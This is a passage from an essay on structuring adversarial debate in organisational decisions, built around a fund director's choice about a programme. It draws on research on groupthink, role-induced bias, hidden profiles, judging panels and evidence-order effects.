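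Destler was less hopeful about the custodian. In *Multiple Advocacy* (1972), a comment on George's paper, he objected that George had defined the job carefully but paid very little attention to how anyone would get the power to do it. George had cited Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's special assistant, as someone with a suitably limited role, but Destler replied that Cutler seemed to have had far less influence than a custodian would need. An assistant at the fund would have the same trouble if she asked for records and the programme manager claimed to be too busy to provide them.

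He also worried about what happens after the decision. Destler, quoting Theodore Sorensen, who had worked for Kennedy, notes that a president who chooses between two pieces of advice is also choosing between two advisers. Sorensen thought a president would therefore give more attention to the person who had to carry out the decision than to a "kibitzer", and would be slow to overrule a cabinet officer who had staked his pride on the outcome. This gives an advantage to whoever runs things, even if both sides have the same statistician.

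George's paper contains a partial answer. He thought that a capable analytical staff reporting directly to the executive would restrain what the partisans could claim, and the fund's analyst does this with his table of ten sites. But the director still has to get the manager to hand over her files, by telling both teams in advance that the assistant's requests are the director's own.

The assistant also has to stay neutral. In *Presidential Decision Making*, a survey of research on American presidents, Pfiffner (2005) allows a neutral broker to give the president advice, as long as it doesn't unfairly undermine anyone else's. If the broker becomes an advocate, the president has to make sure that every view gets a hearing. Advisers who no longer trust the broker to report their views will go to the president privately.

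There is little evidence that the whole system produces better decisions. Pfiffner cites a comparison of two decisions on Vietnam. Eisenhower, who liked to hear people with different responsibilities debate in front of him, decided against sending ground troops in 1954, while Lyndon Johnson, who discouraged debate, escalated in 1965. The contrast fits George's theory, but the two presidents faced different situations, and historians chose the cases knowing how the war had ended.

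Laboratory evidence didn't help much either, because the experiment George discusses didn't test the rule that matters most for a president or a fund director, in which one person decides after hearing the discussion. Joseph Bower had 58 simulated budget committees, each made up of three Harvard business students, decide by majority or unanimous vote. George suspected that a leader with the final say could keep the benefits of conflict while preventing the deadlock it causes in committees, which Bower's results neither confirmed nor ruled out.

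### Picking the members

Even when both sides have equal resources, the choice of members can settle the answer in advance. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let panels of outsiders challenge the official estimate of Soviet forces. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes chaired the panel on Soviet aims, now usually known as Team B. The panel wrote in its report that the organisers had deliberately chosen people with a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies held.

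The argument for doing so was reasonable. American estimates in the 1960s had repeatedly put future Soviet missile numbers too low, and critics who shared the agencies' assumptions were unlikely to notice the next mistake. But Team B predictably reached a grim conclusion, and in 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee complained that the panel represented only one segment of informed opinion.

Team B also expected the Soviet air force to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the number it turned out to have. Team B found no sign that Soviet forces had deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway. Failing to find a system should make its existence less likely. A panel with one convinced doubter on it might have caught this mistake.

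The pairing also caused trouble. The CIA's own analysts, some of them junior to the generals and former officials on the panel, had to produce a balanced estimate, and nobody was assigned to argue that the Soviet threat was smaller than the estimate said. So a partisan team faced a neutral one, and in the experiment by Lind and colleagues, that combination turned an even record into a 60–40 one.

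The director can still choose critics who have made up their minds, since sincere critics usually have. But she should call them critics, not an "independent review", and give them opponents who are equally free to argue. It also helps if the critics doubt the programme for different reasons. If one distrusts the comparison group and another thinks the staff costs will double, they are less likely to let a bad argument through just because it counts against the programme.

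### Paying a critic

Warren Buffett thinks company directors should pay someone to argue against a proposed takeover. In his shareholder letter in Berkshire Hathaway's *2009 Annual Report*, he complains about how boards discuss takeovers paid for with the buyer's own shares. Investment bankers tell the directors what the target is worth, but in more than fifty years on boards, he had never heard the bankers or the managers discuss the true value of the shares the buyer would give up.

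This omission can cost a great deal. Suppose a company whose shares trade at $60 issues 1.5 million of them to buy a business worth $90 million. The deal looks fair at market prices, but if each share is really worth $100, the company has paid $150 million for a business worth $90 million.

Buffett's remedy is to hire a second adviser to make the case against the deal, with a fee "contingent on the deal not going through". He calls this the only way to get a rational and balanced discussion. Without a second adviser, his advice is, "Don't ask the barber whether you need a haircut." The arrangement resembles the opposed bonuses in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, except that the first adviser already earns more if the deal closes, so the second fee only offsets an existing incentive.

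The adviser's fee for a rejected deal must be large enough to make a thorough critique worth her effort. Suppose the board would reject the deal 10% of the time with no critic and 30% of the time after a thorough critique, which costs the adviser $50,000 in work. The critique raises her chance of a fee by 20 percentage points, so the fee must be at least $50,000/0.2, or $250,000. The company would then pay her $75,000 on average, of which $25,000 rewards her for rejections that would have happened without her. If the board almost never rejects a deal, a critic will want a very large fee or won't do the work.

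A critic on these terms will also oppose every deal. Her recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 1, because she would make it whatever the deal was worth, so the directors should ignore it. They are paying her to find things they can check, such as a sensible valuation of their own shares. If there is little to check, they would get only rhetoric from her.

A flat fee removes an adviser's reason to slant the case, but also some of the reason to work. An adviser who hopes for more business from the managers will still go easy on their deal, so it matters that in Buffett's version the directors hire the critic themselves. The fund's director can't decently offer her staff a bonus for getting a programme cancelled, but she can make sure that the programme manager doesn't write the junior analyst's next appraisal. This costs nothing and probably matters more to the analyst than a bonus would.

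### Working apart and working together

The teams also need to know whether they may talk to each other before the hearing. *Constructive controversy and decision making* (Johnson, 2015) describes a drug company deciding whether to buy or build a chemical plant. Its president set up a team for each option. The "buy" team found over 100 suitable plants, cut the list to 20, then to 3, and picked one. The "build" team contacted dozens of engineering firms and took four months to choose a design. Nine months after they began, the teams presented their cases and attacked each other's.

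The two options turned out to cost about the same, and the company chose to build because the new plant could be near its headquarters. It had known about that advantage from the start, since the "build" team's instructions specified the location. The nine months were still useful, because a large difference in cost would have outweighed the convenience, and the company couldn't rule one out until both teams had found their best plant. But this is a single success story, and nobody knows how the bought plant would have performed.

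Working separately suits this kind of problem. Each team had a lot to discover, and a team that kept hearing about its rival's progress might have given up early or copied it. The fund's teams have less to discover and more to interpret, so if they work separately, they may spend the whole hearing arguing from different measures, with one side using costs per family and the other costs per site.

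Johnson's procedure, constructive controversy, continues beyond the debate. After each side has presented its case and challenged the other's, the two exchange roles, and each presents the opposing case as well as it can. They then stop advocating and write a joint conclusion. Exchanging roles exposes misunderstandings quickly. If the critics can't state the advocates' argument in a form that the advocates accept, the director has found out that the critics have been attacking something else. (Unlike a side swap, this exchange tests the teams and not the director.)

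A joint conclusion is riskier for a director who decides alone, because two teams that have to agree on a text may bargain away the disagreement she most needs to hear about. She can instead ask for a page listing the facts both teams accept, the claims they still dispute and the evidence that would settle each dispute. She should also keep both teams' original cases, unaltered.

A lighter version needs only two people, one writing the reasons for a project and the other the reasons against. The critic answers prompts such as how the project might fail, or what harm it might do if it worked, and the advocate answers the opposite ones. The two should talk while they write, because reasons for and against usually make sense only in relation to each other, and two people writing alone would produce disconnected lists. Compared with an open discussion, this format gives less weight to status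 and social confidence, and it may spare the project's author some discouragement. It works best for a small grant, for which two teams would cost more than the mistake they might prevent.

Whatever the format, the director should tell people what their arguing is meant to achieve. *Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality* (Stevens and Cohen, 2020) distinguishes an adversarial attitude, arguing to win, from an adversarial stance, taking a side and concentrating on its reasons. A person can take a side in order to help everyone reach the right conclusion, and may even pause to help an opponent who is struggling to put an argument into words. Stevens and Cohen admit that the attitude and the stance tend to go together in practice. But the director can ask for the stance without the attitude by telling people to make the strongest case that the evidence supports and to correct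 any false statement, even one that helps their own side.

### How a role changes its holder's estimate

Several experiments suggest that the role of advocate changes a person's private opinion as well as what he says in public. If the director takes the advocate aside during a break and asks, "Honestly, what are the chances that this works?", his answer may therefore be biased by the role even if he is candid.

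Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to read the same offenders' files. They led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two well-known risk scales. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores.

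The largest difference between the two groups' average scores was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen expert for the prosecution would score the same offender higher than a randomly chosen expert for the defence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. These experts were professionals using standard instruments, and the difference came only from who they thought was paying them.

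Payment isn't necessary, however. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a classroom exercise with 391 law students. In groups of three, they held a mock Supreme Court argument about an insider-trading case, with one student arguing for the government, one for the trader and one playing a justice. In most academic terms, the students learned their roles in class and had 15 to 30 minutes to read before a ten-minute argument. Afterwards they anonymously predicted who would win.

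Half the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of the justices and a fifth of those who had argued for the trader. Students were assigned their roles at random or, in some terms, alphabetically, so the 30-point gap between the two sides must come from the roles. The gap was about as large among students who had known their side for five days.

Just before some of the students made their predictions, Spamann also showed them a message that reminded them they had been advocates and asked for their opinion as neutral, sober observers. The director does more or less the same thing during the break. The gap was 26 points among students who saw the message and 31 among comparable students who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 51 of the students who had argued a side saw the message, so the message may have helped somewhat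 more than this difference suggests, or not at all.

In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2013) had participants act as prosecutor or defence counsel and then predict the court's ruling. Participants still leaned towards their own side after they had given up the role and stood to earn substantial money for an accurate prediction, so it is hard to believe that they were shading their answers out of loyalty. Engel and Glöckner's preferred explanation is that people building a case revalue the evidence as they go. Whatever fits the case comes to look stronger and whatever conflicts with it weaker, until the whole record seems to point one way. Engel and Glöckner also cite research in which such shifts faded after a while, so a week's delay might help.

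Simon (2025) argues in *The Adversarial Bias*, a review of the American legal system, that the effect extends beyond predictions to the role-holder's motives and emotions. If so, telling the teams to argue cooperatively won't fully protect them from it. Spamann's students leaned toward their assigned side even though they had nothing to gain from either verdict.

Suppose the fund's advocate answers 70% and the critic, asked the same question, answers 40%. A gap of that size could come entirely from their roles. The midpoint, 55%, is right only if the two are equally biased in opposite directions, and Spamann points out that a gap can arise when only one side is biased. His 30-point gap is compatible with 70% of the students having no bias at all, but the director can't tell whether her advocate is unbiased.

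If the director has to assign sides, she can do better by having everyone read the table and write down an estimate before she tells them which side they are on. Spamann thinks a neutral first look might leave people with more neutral expectations, though he didn't test this. Asking early won't work for the programme manager, who took her side years ago. But a sincere critic's low estimate may reflect something she noticed before she had a role, so the director should ask what it was.

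Besides asking the advocate to be candid, she can ask for a written list of the weaknesses in the advocate's own case. Spamann cites an experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff in which writing such a list eliminated the participants' bias. In another, by Schweizer, having participants estimate the separate inputs to a probability calculation and then see the result also worked. Neither study used lawyers or legal questions, so they are more relevant to a charity than to a court. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) found that prompts designed to counter bias reduced it in law students' predictions of what a judge would decide, but not in their views of what would be fair. So the director may get a more useful answer by asking the advocate how many of the next twenty sites will meet their targets than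 by asking whether the programme deserves the money.

She should get the probability itself from the analyst who made the table, because he hasn't argued for either team. If his figure differs from both of theirs, she can ask each team which fact he has overlooked, and then check their answers.

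## How authority and group discussion change what is said

A week before the hearing, the fund's director tells a colleague that the programme looks promising. The junior analyst, who had planned to say that staff costs would double, hears about the remark and decides to say that they "may need watching". The director will hear a milder case than the analyst believes, without knowing that the director's own remark softened it.

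She may then take the mildness as a good sign. In an office where critics speak freely, they might raise a serious objection to 80% of the programmes that will fail and 20% of those that will succeed. Silence is then four times as likely for a programme that will succeed as for one that will fail, so it raises the director's estimate of success from 40% to 73%. Once the critics know what she hopes to hear, they might object to only 30% of the bad programmes and 10% of the good ones. Silence is then only about 1.3 times as likely for a good programme (90% against 70%) and should raise her estimate only to 46%, but if she has forgotten her remark she will still raise it to 73%.

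### Leaders who state a preference

The psychologist Irving Janis used the word groupthink for what happens when members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop testing their plans. He thought a leader who promotes a favourite solution makes this more likely. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the experiments on his theory and found fairly consistent support for this claim about leaders.

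In 1977 Flowers formed groups of friends and groups of strangers, and trained an accomplice to lead each group either directively or openly. Groups with a directive leader suggested fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Whether the members were friends made no difference, although Janis had considered closeness the main cause of groupthink.

Leana's 1985 experiment is closer to the director's situation. Leana picked leaders who had been influential on earlier tasks. Some were directive and stated their preferred solution early, while others encouraged everyone to take part. Groups with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's, but their members privately agreed with it less. So if the director announces a view and everyone agrees, she has learned very little about what they think.

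A later experiment, *Testing the groupthink model*, similarly found that groups whose leaders promoted their own solution discussed fewer facts and decided more quickly. These groups didn't necessarily decide badly, since a group can save time by skipping facts that don't matter. In a study included in Esser's review, Moorhead and Montanari found that leaders who pushed a favourite discouraged dissent, but that their groups considered more alternatives.

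In *A Directive Leadership Style in Group Decision Making*, Peterson (1997) distinguished between directive leaders arguing for a particular outcome and regulating how the group reaches its decision. Control of the process strongly predicted how well groups worked and how good their outcomes were. Arguing for an outcome was related to far fewer results, and less coherently, so Peterson thinks standard advice exaggerates its harm.

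The director can therefore be firm about procedure while leaving the answer open. For example, she can insist that the advocates reply to an objection before anyone changes the subject. Keeping her opinion to herself in the meantime has almost no downside, so it is worth doing even if Peterson is right.

### Leaders who do most of the talking

A leader can also keep others from sharing information without favouring an option. *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) reports three experiments in which some team leaders first wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone. The exercise made them feel more powerful but gave them no new powers.

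In the first experiment, 20 student teams simulated an Everest climb on a computer. Each member had different information about things such as weather, health and supplies. Teammates estimated that leaders who had written about power did 33% of the talking and that the other leaders did 19%. An equal share in a team of five would be 20%. Teams whose leaders felt powerful achieved 59% of their goals, compared with 76% for the other teams.

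The second experiment gave 48 teams of three a murder mystery to solve. All three members had the same 45 clues, and eight more clues were each given to only one member. One member of every team wrote about either power or a trip to the supermarket. In half the teams, that person also wore a badge saying "LEADER". Among the teams with a badge, 25% named the right suspect when the leader had written about power, compared with 75% when the leader had written about the supermarket. Among the teams without a badge, the writing topic made no significant difference.

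People who had written about power seemed slightly more domineering with or without the badge. But only those with the badge talked for a larger share of the time, which suggests that their teammates tolerated the domineering behaviour because of the title. The fund's staff won't forget their director's title, so she can't rely on them to interrupt her.

In the third experiment, 38 teams of four chose a chief financial officer. None of the nine teams whose leader had written about power chose the best candidate, while five of the nine comparison teams did. Other leaders read a short reminder that every member had something unique to contribute, and at least half of their teams chose the best candidate, whether or not the leader had written about power. The reminder's effect fell a little short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so this remedy is promising but unproven.

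The results also call for caution because Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers, faced accusations in 2021 of fabricating data in at least four of her studies. She denies them. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and in November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight claims in her lawsuit against the university, according to *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026). Gino has since asked the judge to reconsider one of the claims, according to *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026).

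The Many Co-Authors project asked Gino's collaborators where the data in their joint papers came from. It covers every article she co-wrote, so a listing there is not an accusation. The collaborators' answers, which the project has not checked, link her to the data for all three of these experiments, so it is safest to treat the exact figures as unconfirmed. The general direction of the results has some independent support, because Fodor and Smith found in 1982 that groups shared less information and considered fewer solutions when their leader had a strong need for power.

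### Kennedy's two decisions on Cuba

In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. In October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he got them removed without a war. Many of the same people advised Kennedy both times, which is why Janis emphasized the comparison.

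In Janis's account, Kennedy let the CIA officials who had designed the invasion dominate the meetings about it. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, opposed the plan in memos but said little in the meetings, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told him to keep his doubts to himself. When Senator William Fulbright attacked the plan in front of everyone, the president then asked the advisers for their verdicts one by one, without requiring anyone to answer Fulbright.

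During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy stayed away from some of the early meetings so that his advisers would talk more freely. They split into groups, wrote competing papers for an air strike and a naval blockade, and criticised each other's drafts before Kennedy chose the blockade.

Parts of this account are disputed. McCauley, whose 1989 reanalysis Esser describes, argued that the missile crisis involved two decisions. The advisers first agreed, quickly and with little argument, that they needed a tough military response, and then carefully considered what kind. McCauley counted the first decision as groupthink, so even the model case of open debate began with an assumption that the group had hardly examined.

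McCauley also checked each of Janis's cases for eight conditions that might produce groupthink. He found five before the Bay of Pigs and five in the careful choice of a blockade. He found three in the Pearl Harbor case, which Janis considered groupthink, and four in the Marshall Plan, which Janis considered a good decision. Counting the conditions therefore doesn't separate the bad decisions from the good ones. McCauley thought the useful signs were a group's isolation, the similarity of its members and a leader who promotes a view.

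Kennedy secretly recorded many of the missile-crisis meetings, and Sheldon Stern, who studied the recordings, found that Robert Kennedy pressed for military action far more than he admitted in his memoir. The full committee's debate helped produce the blockade, but the president and a few advisers met privately and agreed on part of the settlement, an offer to remove American missiles from Turkey. They kept the offer from most of the committee. Roderick Kramer argued that Janis's account of the Bay of Pigs overrated group dynamics and underrated politics. Eisenhower's government had begun the operation, and a new president who cancelled it might have looked weak.

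The two situations also differed in other ways. By 1962, the Bay of Pigs had badly embarrassed Kennedy and given him reason to distrust confident officials. Aerial photographs also gave all his advisers the same evidence, whereas in 1961 the CIA had both proposed the invasion and supplied most of the information about it. That arrangement was close to a consultancy, and changing how polite the meetings were might not have changed it much.

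Studies of more cases agree that the decision process matters. Herek, Janis and Huth found that among 19 international crises, those with more faults in the decision process had worse outcomes for the United States. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) traced such faults to conditions that included leaders who were not usually impartial and groups that did not usually follow methodical procedures. In a comparison of ten decisions, Tetlock and colleagues also found that faulty structure and procedure mattered, but a group's closeness did not.

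Researchers in this field mostly rely on accounts by people who knew how each decision had turned out, and who may have noticed the procedural faults for that reason. But Tetlock's team classed the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran as a careful decision, so they weren't just sorting successes from failures. *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, the introduction to a collection of papers, notes that the contributors hold the full range of opinions on groupthink theory even though they use the same evidence.

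### Facts that only one person knows

A group can miss the best answer even when its leader says nothing, if the facts supporting that answer are split among its members. This situation is called a hidden profile. For example, a director asks three staff members which of two charities, North or South, should run the programme. All three know the same two points in South's favour. North has three points in its favour, but each person knows a different one. Each person therefore prefers South, by two reasons to one, although together they have three reasons for North and only two for South.

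Talking should solve the problem, but a fact that three people know has three chances to come up, while a fact that one person knows has only one. If each person mentions any given fact half the time, a shared fact comes up with probability

$$1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$$

and an unshared one with probability 0.5. All three of North's advantages come up only one time in eight. In a real meeting the odds may be worse, because the person who knows something good about North also prefers South and may see no point in bringing it up.

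In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read everything, 83% of the groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers scattered the facts in that candidate's favor among the members, fewer than a quarter did, even though each group still had all the information between them. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this arrangement, which is called a hidden profile. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups made better decisions when they brought out more of the facts that not everyone had.

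A devil's advocate can help somewhat by weakening everyone's confidence in South, which gives them a reason to look at North again, but he can't supply a fact that only another member knows. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that teams with a devil's advocate made better choices, but it warns that the benefit may shrink when the profile is more deeply hidden. It recommends the technique only for teams that are already good at constructive criticism.

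Telling the group who knows what is a more direct remedy. Stasser and colleagues found in 1995 that giving people expert roles helped bring out unshared information, according to *Improving deliberation*, a chapter on group decisions. In the fund's case, everyone already has the table of ten site results. But if one critic visited the site in the north and another spoke to the families who dropped out, the director should say so when she introduces them. Before the hearing, she can also ask each person to write down anything relevant that the others probably don't know.

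### When a team talks only to itself

The advocates and the critics each spend days preparing among people who agree with them, and will probably become more convinced as a result. Psychologists call this group polarisation, the tendency of a group that leans one way to lean further that way after discussion.

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie studied residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members of each group also ended up with more similar views, even in their anonymous answers.

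One common explanation is that people who lean the same way mostly know arguments for the same side, so each of them hears new reasons to lean further. Another is that nobody wants to look less committed than the rest. The director would want to know which had happened, because leaning further after hearing new reasons can be sensible.

Say that three advocates have each visited a different site, and each has seen one encouraging sign that is twice as likely if the programme works. Starting at 40%, each of them should now believe 57%. If the signs are independent and the three advocates share them, the odds become

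$$\frac{2}{3} \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = \frac{16}{3}$$

which is a probability of 84%. They are right to be more confident together than any of them was alone. If all three had seen the same sign at the same site, they would have nothing to add to one another's evidence and should stay at 57%. A morning of agreeing with each other might still take them to 84%, and the director would hear the same number in both cases.

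She can tell the cases apart by collecting a private estimate from each person before the team first meets and again after its last meeting. If the estimates have risen, she asks what the members learned from each other. Learning of three signs from three sites would justify the change. If they can only say that "the more we discussed it, the clearer it became", she should go back to the first estimates.

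This is a disadvantage of having the teams prepare separately, which otherwise helps each team find its best case. A short visit from an opponent halfway through would probably help, provided the team has to answer the opponent's main point in writing.

### A good forecaster who gave way

The director faces social pressure too. *Improving deliberation* describes a 1989 experiment in which Janet Sniezek asked groups of five undergraduates to forecast the next month's sales at a campus shop from the previous 14 months' figures. Each student first made a private forecast, and the average of the five served as a benchmark. Each group then produced a forecast using one of four methods.

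| Method | What the group did | Reduction in error compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Discussed who was the best forecaster and submitted that person's figure | 7.5% |
| Delphi | Gave anonymous estimates in several rounds, without meeting, until they agreed | 2.3% |
| Dialectic | Listed reasons why sales might be higher or lower than the average, then revised it | 1.3% |
| Consensus | Talked until they agreed | 0.8% |

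The groups that chose a dictator did best, so their members seem to have been fairly good at recognising who could forecast well. But the dictators changed their forecasts after the discussion, always towards the group's average, which raised their error by 8.5%.

For example, if actual sales will be $104,000, the dictator forecasts $100,000 and the group's average is $80,000, then moving halfway to the average, to $90,000, raises his error from $4,000 to $14,000. If he had first forecast $130,000, moving halfway would have reduced his error. Moving towards the average is a good policy for an ordinary forecaster, but a poor one for someone much more accurate than the rest of the group.

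Sniezek warned against generalising from small groups of undergraduates doing a single kind of task. The students also chose their dictator for skill at forecasting, while the fund's director got her job for many reasons and may be no better than her staff at predicting whether a programme will work. She can't assume that her first figure is worth protecting.

Still, she can distinguish a change based on evidence from one caused by social pressure. If she raises her estimate from 40% to 55% because the advocates showed her that the failed sites had opened six months late, she has learned something. She has probably drifted toward the group's view if she raised it because seven people seemed to expect her to. This drift is easier to catch if she writes down her estimate before the hearing and notes a reason beside every later change.

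### One judge or three

If one person can drift, it is tempting to replace her with a panel. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, will be right by majority whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The panel is right 78.4% of the time, which means about eight more correct decisions in every hundred. Five such judges would be right about 84% of the time.

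The gain depends on the judges making different mistakes. Suppose that on half the questions all three share one judgement, perhaps because two of them always follow the third on financial matters. On those questions the panel is no better than one person, so its overall accuracy falls from 78.4% to 74.2%, which halves the gain over a single judge's 70%.

Stopping the judges from talking to each other doesn't fully solve this, because they have still heard the same advocates. If the critics never found out that the pilot sites had unusually keen staff, none of the judges can take it into account. If the advocates tell a moving but misleading story about one family, all three judges may well be misled. Suppose the hearing misleads every judge on one question in five, and on the rest each judge is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. A panel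 of three deciding by majority vote is right only 76.6% of the time, and even a panel of a thousand couldn't do better than 80%, because adding judges corrects only the errors that each makes alone. Panels judging AI debates are limited in the same way.

The judges also have to be good enough. Three people who are each right 40% of the time will be right by majority only 35% of the time. Adding weaker judges can make a strong judge's decisions worse. If the director is right 80% of the time and two colleagues are each right 60% of the time, a majority of the three voting independently will be right 74.4% of the time, so she would do better to decide alone.

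A panel makes most sense when several people are about equally good at judging the question, nobody knows which of them is best, and a mistake would be much worse than the loss of their time. It also makes sense when the director has a personal stake, for example because she designed the pilot. The members should vote before they discuss the case, since counting their votes can provide the benefit of a panel without a discussion. If the fund can afford it, they should also hear different teams, or at least read the site records themselves before anyone presents a case to them.

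If the director must make the decision herself, she can ask two colleagues for separate written verdicts and treat them as advice. She could also borrow the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates with reasons, read one another's, and revise their own. Rowe and Wright found that it beat a simple average of individual estimates in 12 of the 14 studies they reviewed. Anonymity matters most for the junior analyst, because people can then weigh the analyst's argument against the manager's without being swayed by the manager's job title.

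### Rules for the person in charge

The evidence behind these rules varies a good deal, and some of them rest on a single experiment or on arithmetic.

| What the director should do | What supports it | Signs that it isn't working |
|---|---|---|
| Keep her preference private until both sides have finished | Experiments by Flowers and Leana, though Peterson thinks the harm is overstated | Objections get milder after she speaks, or anonymous opinions differ from spoken ones |
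| Control the procedure and get an answer to every serious objection | Peterson's findings and the case studies of foreign policy | People start giving verdicts while an objection is still unanswered |
| Talk little and ask each person for facts that others lack | Strong evidence on hidden profiles; weaker evidence on talkative leaders | Two hours of discussion add nothing to the analyst's table |
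| Collect private estimates before each team meets | Research on polarisation | A team becomes much surer but can't name a new fact |
| Record her own first estimate and a reason for each change | One small forecasting experiment | Her figure moves steadily towards the average in the room |
| Use a panel only if its members are competent and can judge separately | Arithmetic, which assumes the accuracy figures | All the judges give the same reason, and it came from the same speech |

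A director who has already called the programme promising can no longer follow the first rule. She can't make the staff forget what she said, but she can ask the assistant who supervises the debate to collect anonymous written objections, and she can stay out of the critics' preparation. She can also tell everyone what would change her mind. If she says that a doubling of staff costs would lead her to refuse the money, the junior analyst has a good reason to tell her that costs are going to double.

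## How order, confidence and framing sway the decision

Suppose the junior analyst fully explains to the director why staff costs will double. How much this sways the director may still depend on whether she speaks before or after the advocates, how sure she sounds and how she words it, even though none of these affects what the programme will cost.

### The first word and the last

Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli tested the effect of order in 1972. Two actors spoke for opposite sides in a criminal case, according to the Swiss bulletin Crimiscope. The researchers varied which side went first, and whether each side built up from its weak evidence or opened with its strong evidence. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) reports that whatever came last had significantly more influence in three of the four conditions. Psychologists call this a recency effect; an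 advantage for whatever comes first is a primacy effect. Whoever presented last also had an advantage in the earlier experiment with 50 facts about a tavern brawl, according to Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book.

Legal systems differ on who gets this advantage. The prosecution speaks last in American federal criminal trials, while the defendant does in Germany. Engel and colleagues tested the effect of order with an invented case in which a company accuses an employee, Hans, of robbing its safe. Participants saw twelve pieces of evidence one at a time and couldn't go back. According to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, which summarises the published version, 32% convicted Hans when the evidence of guilt came first and the evidence of innocence came near the end, compared with 40% when the two kinds were mixed.

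The researchers calculated that the evidence made it more than 99.9% likely that Hans was guilty, so speaking last helped the side that was almost certainly wrong.

Experience doesn't seem to protect people from order effects. Enescu and Kuhn sent a filmed mock trial to 1,831 Swiss criminal judges and found a recency effect. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that order influenced experienced tax professionals but their client's wishes didn't, while the reverse was true for inexperienced ones.

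In other experiments, evidence had more influence when it came first. Pennington (1982) thought the earlier studies were too unlike real trials, so he kept more of a trial's structure in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*. His mock jurors convicted most often when the strongest prosecution witnesses came first. In a German study that Crimiscope cites, judges who had read the case file before the trial convicted more often than judges who hadn't. The fund's director may be in a similar position if she read the advocates' proposal months ago, because she will have seen their case first even if the critics open the hearing.

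Spottswood (2015), in *Ordering Proof*, expects early evidence to have more influence than late evidence in most trials (primacy), because people remember it better and interpret later evidence to fit their first theory. He expects the reverse (recency) when the evidence is long and difficult and the decision follows immediately. Nobody can yet predict with much confidence which effect a particular hearing will produce, so the director should guard against both.

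A 1962 experiment by Chester Insko suggests that answering the other side's evidence matters, as well as position. His mock jurors received some statements that covered only one side's evidence and others that also discussed and dismissed the opposing evidence. Order made a difference only when one side answered the other's evidence and its opponent didn't. In those cases the side that answered gained, whether it came first or last.

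Speaking second can also help because a side can choose its evidence after seeing its opponent's. *The order of presentation in trials* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2022) analyses a mathematical model in which both sides can call the same witnesses and no witness can lie. In this model, a side may prefer to go second but never prefers to go first. The fund's teams are in much the same position, since either can present any of the ten sites. If the critics choose their three sites after seeing the advocates' three, they can pick the best replies. Part of the last speaker's advantage may therefore come from better information, which a director has no reason to resist.

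### A model of the order effect

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed an explanation for recency in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, a person adjusts her current belief after each new item, and the size of the adjustment depends on how strong the belief already is. A point against a proposal removes a share of the belief she has. A point in favour closes a share of the gap between her belief and certainty. If $B$ is her belief and $s$ the strength of the point, both between 0 and 1, the simplest version is

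$$\text{after a point against: } B - sB \qquad\qquad \text{after a point in favour: } B + s(1-B)$$

Suppose the director starts at 0.5 and hears one point on each side, each of strength 0.5. If she hears the point in favour first, it closes half the gap to 1 and takes her to 0.75. The point against then halves that to 0.375. In the reverse order, she falls to 0.25 and then closes half the gap to 1, ending at 0.625. If her burden of proof is 50%, she funds the programme only when she hears the point against first.

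She should end at 0.5 whichever point she hears first. A point that moves her from 0.5 to 0.75 has a likelihood ratio of 3, and one that moves her from 0.5 to 0.25 has a ratio of 1/3, so together they cancel. In the model, she makes her mistake at the second step. A ratio of 1/3 should lower her belief by 0.25 from 0.75, but it falls by 0.375, because the model makes stronger beliefs fall further in response to opposing evidence. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

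The model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way, since each point in favour multiplies the remaining gap by $1-s$, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a recency effect for conflicting evidence, as the model predicts, which was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value. The effect remained even after training meant to help participants understand the task.

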